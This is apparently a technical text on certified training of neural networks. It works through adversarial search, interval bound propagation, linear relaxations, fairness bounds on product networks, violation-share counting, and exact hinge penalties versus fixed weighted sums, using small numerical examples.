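$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x), \qquad 0.4 \le x \le 0.6, \qquad \text{required: } f(x) \le 0.15.$$

This function is the distance between $x$ and 0.5. Its largest value on the region is 0.1, at both ends, so the property holds and the correct penalty is zero.

### Searching for a bad input

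The usual search is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used to train image classifiers. It changes the input while the parameters stay fixed:

1. Pick a random point $x'$ in the region.
2. Compute the gradient of $v$ with respect to $x'$, and move every coordinate by a fixed step $s$ in the direction that raises $v$.
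3. Put any coordinate that has left the box back on its edge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, restart from other random points if time allows, and keep the input with the highest $v$.
5. Hold that input fixed and take an ordinary training step on the penalty there.

Steps 2 and 3 together are $x' \leftarrow \Pi_B\big(x' + s\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} v)\big)$, where $\Pi_B$ moves a point to the nearest point in the box. The search has to maximize $v$ rather than the hinge penalty, because the penalty is flat wherever the property holds, so its gradient there is zero. For classifiers, Mądry and colleagues maximize the cross-entropy loss instead.

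Danskin's theorem justifies holding the worst input fixed in step 5, even though changing the parameters also moves that input. If the loss is smooth and has a single worst input, the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient at that input with the input held fixed. The loss is already at its peak there, so a small shift in the input changes it only to second order. In practice the theorem is only a guide, because ReLU networks have kinks and attacks often miss the true maximum.

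In the example, an attack that starts at 0.52 climbs to 0.6, finds $f = 0.1$ and correctly gives no penalty. But suppose the second ReLU counted double, so that the network computed

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x).$$

Now the left end reaches 0.2 and breaks the requirement by 0.05. An attack that starts to the right of 0.5 and takes small steps still climbs to 0.6, where the value is 0.1, so it gives no penalty. An attack cannot overestimate the worst case, because it reports the value at a real input.

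Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar losses, so they conjectured that no gradient-based method would find much worse inputs, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows such a case. For one picture of an eight, an attack with 200 steps and 10 restarts found no input that changed the label, but an exhaustive search of the same box found one that the network classified as a two.

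An exact solver can replace the attack, and training then uses its counterexample as in step 5. A solver that stops at the first counterexample can still understate the violation. For $g$, it might return $x = 0.42$, where the violation is 0.01 rather than 0.05. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use the verifier as an optimiser, so that it returns the best input found and a proven limit on how much better any other input could be.

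### Interval bound propagation

The opposite approach is to pass the whole region through the network. Interval bound propagation does this with one interval per value. Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$. A linear layer with matrix $W$ and vector $b$ turns them into

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix with every minus sign removed. A ReLU never decreases, so it is enough to apply it to both ends of the interval. The whole calculation costs about two ordinary passes through the network, and it is differentiable in the parameters, so gradient descent can lower the bound directly.

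In the example, the input interval has centre 0.5 and radius 0.1. Both $x - 0.5$ and $0.5 - x$ lie between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, so both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 0.1, and their sum lies between 0 and 0.2. The upper limit of 0.2 exceeds the requirement by 0.05, so training penalises a network that already satisfies the property.

The error comes from the addition step. One ReLU reaches 0.1 only at $x = 0.6$ and the other only at $x = 0.4$, but the intervals don't include this information, so the method adds two maxima that never occur together.

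If training removes this penalty by shrinking the whole function, it has to multiply $f$ by 0.75, which lowers the true maximum to 0.075, half of what the requirement allows. The network then can't fit data that call for a value of 0.1 at the ends.

A verifier can avoid this error by splitting the region. On $[0.4, 0.5]$ the first ReLU is always zero, on $[0.5, 0.6]$ the second is, and the interval bound on each half is exactly 0.1. Together, these two easily computed bounds prove the property, which the single bound over the whole region could not. Training rarely splits regions because it has to repeat the calculation for every example at every step.

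For a classifier, the same bounds give a verified loss. The method takes the lower limit $\underline{y}_c$ of the correct label's score and the upper limit $\overline{y}_i$ of every other score, and computes the ordinary loss as if the network had produced these values:

$$L_{\text{ver}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne c} e^{\,\overline{y}_i - \underline{y}_c}\Big).$$

If $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss at the input an attack has found, $L^*$ is the true worst-case loss, and $L_{\text{ver}}$ is the verified loss, then $L_{\text{adv}} \le L^* \le L_{\text{ver}}$. A cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, but a verified loss below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on one image is enough to prove that the correct label outscores each of the others throughout the box, because every exponential in the sum is then less than 1.

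Gowal and colleagues tighten the last step by subtracting the scores before bounding them. Suppose two labels have scores $h$ and $h + 1$, where $h$ lies between 0 and 2. The first score minus the second is always $-1$, but bounding the scores separately gives $[0, 2]$ and $[1, 3]$, which would allow the first label to win by up to 1. Merging the subtraction into the last layer gives the correct difference.

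Depth makes the problem worse. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found that most linear layers widen the boxes by a factor of between 10 and 100. A ReLU roughly halves a wide box. Even at a factor of 10, three linear layers with two ReLUs between them turn a radius of 0.01 into 2.5. Early in training, the bounds are so loose that the loss can be unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with a radius of zero and increase it slowly, while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the verified loss until the two count equally. Training this way changes the network so that its interval bounds end up close to the exact answers.

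### Linear relaxations

A linear relaxation avoids the mistake in the example by keeping each bound as a function of the input. If the value $z$ entering a ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l),$$

which is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Below the graph, the method can use the line 0, the line $z$, or one in between. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained networks on bounds of this kind. Substituting the lines backwards through the layers produces one linear function of the input that lies above the network's output everywhere in the region. Its maximum over a box is easy to compute: each coordinate goes to its upper end if its coefficient is positive and to its lower end if it is negative.

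In the example, $l = -0.1$ and $u = 0.1$ for both ReLUs, so each line is $0.5z + 0.05$. Their sum is

$$0.5(x - 0.5) + 0.05 + 0.5(0.5 - x) + 0.05 = 0.1.$$

The input cancels, the bound equals the true maximum, and there is no penalty.

Training with a verifier's bounds takes longer than ordinary training. On a small network for handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds, 8.5 seconds with a seven-step attack, and 2 minutes with a later, faster version of Wong and Kolter's method. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that training can be hundreds of times slower. Their compromise, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the inner layers and a linear relaxation only for the final output.

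Linear relaxations are usually tighter than intervals, but not always. If the region in the example grows to $[0.4, 0.7]$, the lower line that Wong and Kolter use puts the minimum of $f$ at $-0.033$, while intervals give the correct value of 0. Intervals can be much tighter on networks trained with them. On one such digit network, Zhang and colleagues found that interval bounds failed to verify 11 per cent of the test images at radius 0.3, while the linear relaxation CROWN failed on 65 per cent.

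Training depends on more than tightness. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, investigated why training on tighter relaxations often yields networks with fewer provable inputs than training on intervals. They prove that a strictly tighter relaxation can always reach at least as high a certified accuracy, so this would not happen with a perfect optimiser. They attribute it to the shape of the loss. CROWN, for example, bounds a ReLU with input $z \in [l, u]$ from below by 0 when $-l \ge u$ and by the line $z$ otherwise. If the input lies in $[-0.1, 0.1]$, the lower limit is 0. If a tiny parameter change raises $u$ to 0.101, the method switches lines and the limit drops to $-0.1$. The gradient does not reflect such jumps. Other tight relaxations have no jumps, but their losses depend on the parameters in a more complicated way, which also makes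 them hard to minimise.

### Product networks for fairness

For individual fairness, a bound has to cover pairs of inputs. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, join the two copies of the network that a fairness check needs into one product network. Each layer's matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} W & 0 \\ 0 & W \end{pmatrix},$$

so the copies share their parameters but exchange no values. A final layer computes $|f(x) - f(x')|$, using $|a| = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$. The result is an ordinary ReLU network that takes a pair as its input, and any method for bounding a single network also works on it. The upper limit on its output serves as the penalty. Because this limit depends on the region and not on the data, it appears once in the objective, not once per training example.

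Khedr and Shoukry's definition of fairness compares only similar people, meaning those who differ on each attribute $i$ by at most its tolerance $\delta_i$. The bound they train on drops this condition and covers every pair in the domain. They correctly prove that a bound of zero guarantees fairness, but only a network that gives everyone the same score can reach zero. In practice, the penalty discourages all differences in applicants' scores, including legitimate ones such as those due to income. Their separate verifier keeps the similarity condition, so the looser training bound does not affect the final verdict on fairness.

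Writing the second input as $x' = x + d$, with $|d_i| \le \delta_i$, would restore the condition, because the pairs then form a box in $x$ and $d$. Li and colleagues use the same substitution to compare nearby states of a controlled system. If the two people may differ only in sex, coded as 0 or 1, $d$ is zero in every other coordinate.

Interval bounds are a poor choice here because they ignore that both scores depend on the same $x$. Suppose $f(x) = x$, with $x$ between 0 and 1 and $|d| \le 0.1$. The scores $f(x)$ and $f(x + d)$ never differ by more than 0.1, but interval bounds place the first in $[0, 1]$ and the second in $[-0.1, 1.1]$, which allows a gap of 1.1. A linear relaxation cancels the shared $x$, since $x - (x + d) = -d$, and gives a bound of 0.1.

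### Losses between the attack and the bound

Several methods combine an attack with a bound. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, applies interval bounds to a small box around the attack's result. If the original box has centre $x$ and radius $\delta$, the method

1. runs an attack to find a bad input $x_{\text{adv}}$,
2. chooses a smaller radius $\tau\delta$, with $\tau$ between 0 and 1,
3. moves $x_{\text{adv}}$ just far enough towards $x$ for the small box to fit inside the original one, which gives the new centre $x_\tau$, and
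4. computes the verified loss on the small box.

Writing $B(x, \delta)$ for the box with centre $x$ and radius $\delta$, the formula is

$$L_{\text{SABR}} = L_{\text{ver}}\big(B(x_\tau,\, \tau\delta)\big), \qquad x_\tau = \Pi_{B(x,\,(1-\tau)\delta)}(x_{\text{adv}}).$$

MTL-IBP is simpler. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, take a weighted average of the two losses:

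$$L_{\text{MTL}} = (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{ver}}.$$

"Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations" calls a family of losses expressive if a single parameter moves the loss continuously from the attack loss to the verified loss while keeping it between the two. SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP all qualify. CC-IBP averages the attack's score differences with their verified bounds before applying the loss.

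Suppose the attack in the example has found $x = 0.6$. With $\tau = 0.5$, SABR's small box is $[0.5, 0.6]$, the interval bound is 0.1 and the penalty is zero. With $\tau = 0.8$, the box is $[0.44, 0.6]$, the bound is 0.16 and the penalty is 0.01. MTL-IBP with $\alpha = 0.5$ averages penalties of 0 and 0.05, giving 0.025. CC-IBP with the same $\alpha$ averages the values 0.1 and 0.2, giving 0.15. This just meets the requirement, so the penalty is zero.

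These losses are unsound, meaning that they can be lower than the true worst case. For example, if an attack on $g$ gets stuck at 0.6, SABR with $\tau = 0.5$ bounds $g$ only over the box $[0.5, 0.6]$. The penalty is then zero, although $g$ violates the requirement at the other end of the full input range.

MTL-IBP keeps part of the guarantee. If both terms are hinge penalties and $\alpha > 0$, the total is zero only when the verified penalty is also zero, which proves that the property holds. With cross-entropy, a total below $\alpha \log 2$ is a proof for the same reason. But for small boxes, De Palma and colleagues got their best results with $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 0.01. This puts the threshold below 0.007, and few training losses would fall that low.

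Researchers accept unsound losses because the guarantee can come from a verifier that checks the network after training. The verifier can split regions and spend minutes on each. During training, a bound that is too loose does harm by flattening the network more than the property requires. The loss therefore only has to lead to an accurate network that can be verified.

The training loss does not have to be close to the true worst case. De Palma and colleagues compared several training losses with a much tighter estimate from a verifier, and the most accurate loss did not always produce the best network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) also drops the lower limit. It replaces the attack loss with a measure of how far the network's answers on attacked images are from a second network's answers on the clean images. The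 second network is trained against attacks. Intervals still supply the upper limit, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that interval-based methods currently give the best results.

### Measuring how much of a region violates the property

Attacks and bounds both concern the worst input. The violation share is instead the fraction of the region where the property fails. For the original $f$, it is zero. If the requirement were $f(x) \le 0.05$, the share would be one half, because every $x$ more than 0.05 from the middle would violate it. The share does not reflect how large each violation is.

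Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, compute the share exactly by calling a verifier repeatedly:

1. Ask whether any input in the region violates the property. If none does, the share is 0.
2. Otherwise ask whether any input satisfies it. If none does, the share is 1.
3. Otherwise cut the region in half, repeat for both halves and average the results.

In the paper's small example, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points (87.7 per cent) violate the property. The number of verifier calls grows quickly with problem size, and the paper proves that the task is #P-complete, the counting counterpart of NP-complete.

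An approximate version of the method cuts the region at the median of some sampled violations, keeps one half at random, and repeats until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly. Doubling the count for every cut gives an estimate that is correct on average. The probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds $2^\beta$ times its average is at most $2^{-\beta}$. The method therefore divides each estimate by $2^\beta$ and keeps the smallest of $t$ runs, so the probability that the result exceeds the true share is at most $2^{-\beta t}$, or about 0.1 per cent with $\beta = 1$ and ten runs. The result is a lower limit, so it can show that a network is unsafe but not that it is safe.

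Plain sampling takes much less computation. It estimates the share of inputs that violate the property by testing $m$ random inputs and dividing the number of violations by $m$. If none of 1,000 samples violates the property, the true share is below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but sampling can still miss a rare but serious failure.

Gradient descent can't use such a count directly because its derivative, like that of a single yes-or-no verdict, is zero almost everywhere. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the value of a reward, not its derivative. A network called a policy chooses actions and receives a reward after each one, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

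*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) uses the share this way to train robots to avoid obstacles. Each property names a region of sensor readings and an action that the robot must not choose there. When the robot's readings fall within one of these regions, the method samples other readings from it, estimates the share for which the policy would choose the forbidden action, and subtracts that share from the reward. (The paper's formula for a property requires the forbidden action to score below every other action, which is stricter than necessary, but the algorithm counts only the samples on which that action scores highest.) If the robot reaches an unsafe state that no property covers, the method creates a new property from the surrounding region and the action just taken.

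The more common penalty in this field is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise, so the robot has to collide many times to learn where the danger lies. The share also reflects what the policy would do in nearby situations the robot has not been in. However, the signal is indirect, because the learning method attributes the penalty to the action the robot has just taken, while the share comes from decisions at other points in the region.

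Marchesini and colleagues subtract the share without weighting it, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. The penalty for a single step in a region where the policy always chooses the forbidden action is therefore as large as the reward for reaching the goal.

The table compares the signals. In it, "zero" refers to a hinge penalty or a share. Any proof covers only the region checked and the current parameters. Gowal and colleagues measured the times on the small digit network, where ordinary training took 1.5 seconds per epoch.

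| Signal | Cost | Direction of error | What zero proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty at an attack's result | several passes per step; 8.5 seconds per epoch | too low | nothing about untested inputs |
| Exact maximum from a solver | seconds to hours per region, or no answer | none | the property holds |
| Interval bound | about two extra passes; 3.5 seconds per epoch | too high | the property holds |
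| Linear relaxation | 2 minutes per epoch; more on larger networks | too high, usually by less | the property holds |
| Bound on a product network | a bound on a network twice the size | too high | all pairs covered by the bound get equal scores |
| SABR | an attack plus an interval bound | either way | nothing about the whole region |
| MTL-IBP with $\alpha > 0$ | an attack plus an interval bound | either way | the property holds |
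| Exact violation share | many solver calls | none | the property holds |
| Share from $m$ random samples | one pass per sample | either way | the true share is probably below $3/m$ |

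## What a weighted sum of penalties can and cannot achieve

The simplest way to combine penalties is to choose one weight per property before training and then minimise the weighted sum $L + \sum_i w_i R_i$. Developers usually have a different problem in mind. They want the lowest task loss among the networks that meet every property:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(\theta) \le e_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

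where $g_i$ is a quantity such as the worst score in a region, and $e_i$ is its limit. This is a constrained problem. Minimising a weighted sum solves it in some cases and not in others. It depends on the shape of the functions, and on whether the penalty grows with $g_i$ itself or only with the amount by which $g_i$ exceeds its limit.

### When a fixed weight gives the right answer

Suppose the target output is 3, a property caps the output at 2, and training can set the output $x$ directly. The task loss is $(x-3)^2$, so the best output that satisfies the property is $x = 2$. Adding a penalty $c\,x$ to the loss moves the minimum to $x = 3 - c/2$. A weight of $c = 2$ therefore gives the constrained solution. A weight of 1 gives 2.5, which violates the property, and a weight of 3 gives 1.5, which satisfies the property but is less accurate than necessary.

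The correct weight is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, which is the rate at which the best achievable task loss falls as the limit rises. Raising the limit from 2 to 2.1 lowers the best loss by 0.19, from 1 to 0.81, or about 2 per unit.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that this weight works whenever the problem is convex and the multipliers exist. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Even then, the constrained solution may be only one of many minimisers of the weighted sum. For example, minimising $x$ subject to $x \ge 1$ has a multiplier of 1, and the weighted sum is $x + (1 - x) = 1$ for every $x$, so minimising it does not single out the correct answer, $x = 1$. A strictly convex task loss, such as the square above, prevents this.

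In practice nobody knows the multiplier in advance, because finding it means solving the constrained problem. Neural network losses are also not convex.

### Why some compromises are out of reach

Ramirez and colleagues use an example adapted from Degrave and Korshunova's *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021) to show what can go wrong. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le e$. Since $\cos x$ falls as $x$ grows, the best choice is the largest $x$ that the limit allows. For $e = 0.6$, this is where $\sin x = 0.6$ and $\cos x = 0.8$, and the Lagrange multiplier is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$.

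The weighted sum is $\cos x + c \sin x$. Its second derivative, $-\cos x - c\sin x$, is negative, so its minimum must be at one of the two ends. The sum is 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$. With any weight below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x = 1$ and the limit has no effect. With any weight above 1, it is at 0, where $\sin x = 0$ and the task loss is 1 instead of 0.8. At exactly 1, the two ends tie. No weight gives the constrained solution, not even the multiplier, 0.75, which gives $x = \pi/2$ and breaks the limit.

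We can see why by plotting each possible solution as a point, with its task loss on one axis and the constrained quantity on the other. Solutions with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and minimising the sum moves this line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching the set of points. Changing the weight changes only the line's slope. If the trade-off curve bulges towards the origin, the line ends up touching it at a different point for each slope. In the cosine example, the curve is a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, so the line always ends up touching it at one of its ends.

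Every point on that quarter circle is on the Pareto front, the set of solutions in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Fixed weights reach only the part of the front that lies on its convex envelope, the shape of a string pulled tight along the side facing the origin.

Degrave and Korshunova point out that a real Pareto front may have both convex and concave stretches. A small change in the weight, or a different starting point, can then move the result from one convex stretch to another. When the desired compromise lies in the gap between them, no weight reaches it, but someone who watches only the total loss would conclude that the weight is sensitive and needs more tuning.

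### Whether real networks have such gaps

As with the cosine, a weighted sum can fail to reach some solutions even in very simple neural networks. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies networks with two linear layers, in which several prediction tasks share the first layer. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its own optimum at once. With fewer units, the tasks compete. The paper analyses the two extremes of this case, a single shared unit and one unit fewer than the number of tasks. The attainable results then form several curved surfaces, and balanced solutions can lie in the valleys where those surfaces meet, where no weighted sum can reach them.

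They also trained a network with one shared unit to predict three torques from a robotics dataset, using 100,000 random combinations of weights. The solutions clustered where the network predicted one or two of the torques well and the rest badly. Two algorithms that look for a direction improving all the losses together found balanced solutions that the weights had missed.

*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), however, notes that in convex problems no algorithm can beat a well-chosen weighted sum trained to convergence. Hu and colleagues report that its experiments on modern networks also found no advantage for specialised multi-task algorithms. They don't dispute those results, but argue that the convex theory can't explain them.

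One explanation is that large networks are flexible enough to fill the gaps. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) shows that, under mild conditions, the mismatch between a constrained problem and its weighted version disappears if training can choose any function, and it bounds the mismatch for networks of finite size. The reason, according to *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026), is that with a rich enough class of models, the set of attainable average losses is convex even though the individual losses are not. A flexible model can behave like network A on some inputs and like network B on the others, which places its average losses between theirs.

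This argument applies to averages over data, but many properties are not averages. If A breaks a safety limit by 0.4 at its worst input and B never breaks it, a network that behaves like A on half the inputs may still break the limit by 0.4. With large networks, there is therefore some reason to expect a smooth trade-off between accuracy and an average fairness gap, but less reason to expect one between accuracy and a requirement that must hold at every point of a region.

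Hu and colleagues propose filling the gaps by keeping two networks and tossing a weighted coin to decide which one answers. In the cosine example, choosing $x = \pi/2$ with probability 0.6 and $x = 0$ otherwise gives an average $\sin x$ of exactly 0.6 and an average task loss of 0.4, half that of the constrained solution. But the system would be unsafe 60 per cent of the time, because it breaks the limit whenever it chooses $x = \pi/2$.

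### Hinge penalties and exactness

The failure in the cosine example comes from penalising $\sin x$ itself. A hinge penalty counts only the excess over the limit:

$$J(x) = \cos x + w \max(0,\ \sin x - 0.6).$$

Below the limit, the penalty is zero and $J$ falls as $x$ rises towards the constrained solution $x^*$. Just above the limit, the slope of $J$ is $-0.6 + 0.8w$, which is positive when $w > 0.75$, so $x^*$ is a local minimum for those weights. The other candidate for the global minimum is $x = \pi/2$, where the task loss is 0 and the penalty is $0.4w$, giving $J = 0.4w$. At $x^*$, $J = 0.8$, so $x^*$ is the global minimum when $w > 2$.

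Both thresholds are exchange rates. A violation pays off if it reduces the task loss by more than it adds to the penalty, so $x^*$ is the best choice when, for every $x$ that breaks the limit,

$$w \;>\; \frac{\cos x^* - \cos x}{\sin x - 0.6}.$$

The right-hand side is the task loss saved per unit of violation. This ratio is close to 0.75, the Lagrange multiplier, for tiny violations and equals $0.8/0.4 = 2$ for the largest possible violation. Dolgopolik (2018), in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*, proves that a large enough weight makes the constrained solution a local minimum if and only if a general version of this ratio stays bounded near that solution.

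A penalty is exact if some finite weight recovers the constrained solution. The standard theorem, in Nocedal and Wright's chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (2006), covers strict local solutions where the usual first-order conditions hold. Such a solution is also a local minimum of the task loss plus hinge penalties for every weight above the largest Lagrange multiplier. Zhou and Lange's *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) gives a stronger result for convex problems. If the constraints meet a mild technical condition, the penalised and constrained problems have the same global solutions. In the example with the output capped at 2, any hinge penalty weight of 2 or more gives $x = 2$, whereas the plain weighted sum needed a weight of exactly 2.

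With several properties, each weight only has to exceed its own multiplier. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) gives a short proof. Let $\theta^*$ be a network that meets every limit, and suppose there are multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ such that, for every $\theta$,

$$L(\theta) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(g_i(\theta) - e_i) \;\ge\; L(\theta^*).$$

The hinge penalty $R_i$ is never smaller than $g_i - e_i$, so replacing one with the other keeps the inequality true. Adding $\sum_i (w_i - \lambda_i) R_i$ to both sides then gives

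$$L(\theta) + \sum_i w_i R_i(\theta) \;\ge\; L(\theta^*) + \sum_i (w_i - \lambda_i)\,R_i(\theta).$$

If every $w_i$ exceeds $\lambda_i$, any violation makes the right-hand side larger than $L(\theta^*)$, the total at $\theta^*$, so every global minimiser meets every limit. The assumption is strong, and the cosine example does not satisfy it, because the inequality requires $\lambda \ge 2$ at $x = \pi/2$ and $\lambda \le 1/3$ at $x = 0$. The hinge penalty is still exact in that example, so the assumption is sufficient but not necessary.

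An exact penalty generally needs a kink at the limit. A smooth penalty that is zero whenever the property holds has zero slope at the limit, so it can't offset the slope of the task loss there. The squared hinge, $w \max(0, \sin x - 0.6)^2$, is a common choice with this weakness. The table gives the value of $\sin x$ at the global minimum for the three kinds of penalty, where the correct value is 0.6.

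| Weight | Plain weighted sum | Hinge | Squared hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.642 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.604 |

With the squared hinge, multiplying the weight by ten divides the remaining violation by about ten, but no finite weight removes it. A verifier would therefore still return a counterexample for every row of the squared-hinge column.

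Translating a property into a penalty can remove the kink without anyone noticing. DL2, for example, translates "or" by multiplying the penalties of the two parts. If one part exceeds its limit by only 0.01, the penalty's slope in the other part is 0.01, so holding the other part at its limit requires a weight 100 times that part's multiplier. If both parts are at their limits, the product is as flat as a squared penalty.

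Ramirez and colleagues criticise the use of fixed weights on the constrained quantities themselves. They exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise violations, as "principled constrained optimization methods". The exemption makes sense because a hinge penalty keeps the limit in the objective, doesn't reward a network for going further below it, and can recover the constrained solution. But in the classical procedure, the user also checks the remaining violation and raises the weight until the violation is within a tolerance. A hinge penalty with a fixed weight omits this step, and if the weight is below the threshold needed to recover the constrained solution, training sacrifices the requirement to improve the rest of the objective, just as it does with a plain weighted sum.

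### Why a very large weight is not enough

Even if every weight above a threshold works, a very large one makes the objective hard to minimise. For the output capped at 2, with a hinge penalty and a step size of 0.01, the gradient just above the cap is $w - 2$. With $w = 3$, one step lowers the output by 0.01. With $w = 200$, one step lowers it by almost 2, to near zero, and the task loss then pulls it back up slowly. Nocedal and Wright warn that too large a weight may require many iterations, and that too small a weight may let the search wander away from the solution.

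The theorems also describe minima, and gradient descent may not find the right one. In the cosine example, $x = \pi/2$ is a local minimum at every weight, because $\sin x$ is flat there and so gives the penalty no slope to push $x$ back. Gradient descent converges there whenever it starts above $\arctan w$. Raising the weight from 3 to 100 shrinks the width of this range of starting points from 0.32 to 0.01 but doesn't eliminate it. Nocedal and Wright call such a point an infeasible stationary point, meaning that it breaks the limit but no small step reduces the violation to first order.

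Even near the right solution, a hinge penalty tends to leave small violations. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) trained small networks to fit 100 noisy points with a function that must never decrease. They applied a linear hinge penalty at 200 places, raising its weight while violations persisted, and then checked the slope at 10,000 places. Only 2 of 100 runs were free of violations. The worst violation in each run averaged 0.0003, compared with 1.2 without a penalty. This may be acceptable for a fitted curve, but it does not prove that the function never decreases.

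Wiedemann and colleagues attribute the problem to the flat part of the hinge. Once the network meets the requirement, the penalty has no gradient, so the next step on the data can push the network back over the limit before the penalty takes effect again. Training for a stricter limit than the property demands would leave some room for this drift but reduce accuracy somewhat. Rounding off the kink makes the objective easier to minimise, but the penalty is then no longer exact. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) explains that the solution then meets the limits only to within a tolerance.

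Because the penalties are exact, the ideal solution is the same whether safety has a weight of 10 or 1,000, provided the network can meet all the properties and every weight is above its threshold. Severity weights change the ideal solution only when some violation remains, either because the properties conflict or because a weight is too low. They also affect the path that training takes. The distortions described next matter in these situations.

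### Units

Suppose training has produced two candidate networks. The developers consider safety ten times as important as fairness or robustness, so they weight the three penalties 10, 1 and 1.

| Network | Safety penalty | Fairness penalty | Robustness penalty | Total | Total with fairness in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 30.3 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 6.1 |

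Network A ranks higher because it is much safer. Recording the fairness gap in percentage points instead of fractions changes A's gap from 0.30 to 30 and B's from 0.05 to 5, so B now ranks higher, even though neither the networks nor anyone's priorities have changed. The new unit multiplies the effective fairness weight by 100, and in this example any factor above 3.2 reverses the ranking.

Dividing the fairness weight by 100 corrects for the change from fractions to percentage points, but only if someone notices the change. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a coefficient has no meaning on its own, because it only weights one quantity relative to others that may be in different units. A limit, by contrast, is in the same units as the quantity it restricts, so changing the unit rescales both. A fairness gap of at most 0.05 is the same requirement as a gap of at most 5 percentage points.

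### Surpluses that hide violations

Suppose that the losses can go below zero, as in temporal logic and Quantitative Linear Logic, and that a network breaks a safety property by 0.5 and meets a fairness property with a surplus of 1.0. With equal weights the total is

$$0.5 + (-1.0) = -0.5.$$

A network that meets both properties exactly scores 0, so training selects the unsafe network. A safety weight above 2 would reverse this comparison, but if the fairness surplus can keep growing, it can eventually outweigh the safety penalty at any fixed weight.

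A hinge penalty prevents this. The fairness surplus contributes $\max(0, -1.0) = 0$, so the total becomes 0.5 and the unsafe network now has the higher penalty. The hinge has to apply to each property separately, because applying it to the sum gives $\max(0, -0.5) = 0$, which hides the violation.

The plain weighted sum in the cosine example has the same fault. It rewards every reduction in $\sin x$, even far below the limit, so for weights above 1 it pushes $\sin x$ to 0. Hinge penalties prevent a surplus from offsetting a violation, but one violation can still be traded for another. In the comparison of networks A and B, which used only hinge penalties, a small enough fairness violation could make up for a larger safety violation.

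### Loose bounds

When a penalty comes from a verified bound, its size depends on both the network's behaviour and how loose the bound is. A property with looser bounds therefore gets a larger penalty than its violations warrant.

Two of the earlier examples show this when they appear in one loss. The first is the scoring function $f(x) = x$, for which interval bounds allow a gap of 1.1 between similar applicants although the true gap is never more than 0.1. If the fairness property permits a gap of 0.1, the function satisfies it exactly, but the penalty is 1.0. The second is the two-ReLU function $g$, whose limit of 0.15 here represents a safety property. The function exceeds this limit by 0.05, and its interval bound of 0.3 gives a penalty of 0.15. With equal weights, the fairness property accounts for 87 per cent of the total penalty even though it already holds, and the violated safety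 property accounts for the rest.

Training would flatten the applicants' scores. If the score is $a x$, the interval bound on the gap is $1.1a$, and the penalty disappears only when $a$ falls to about 0.09. Every score then lies between 0 and 0.09, even though the original scores already met the stated definition of fairness.

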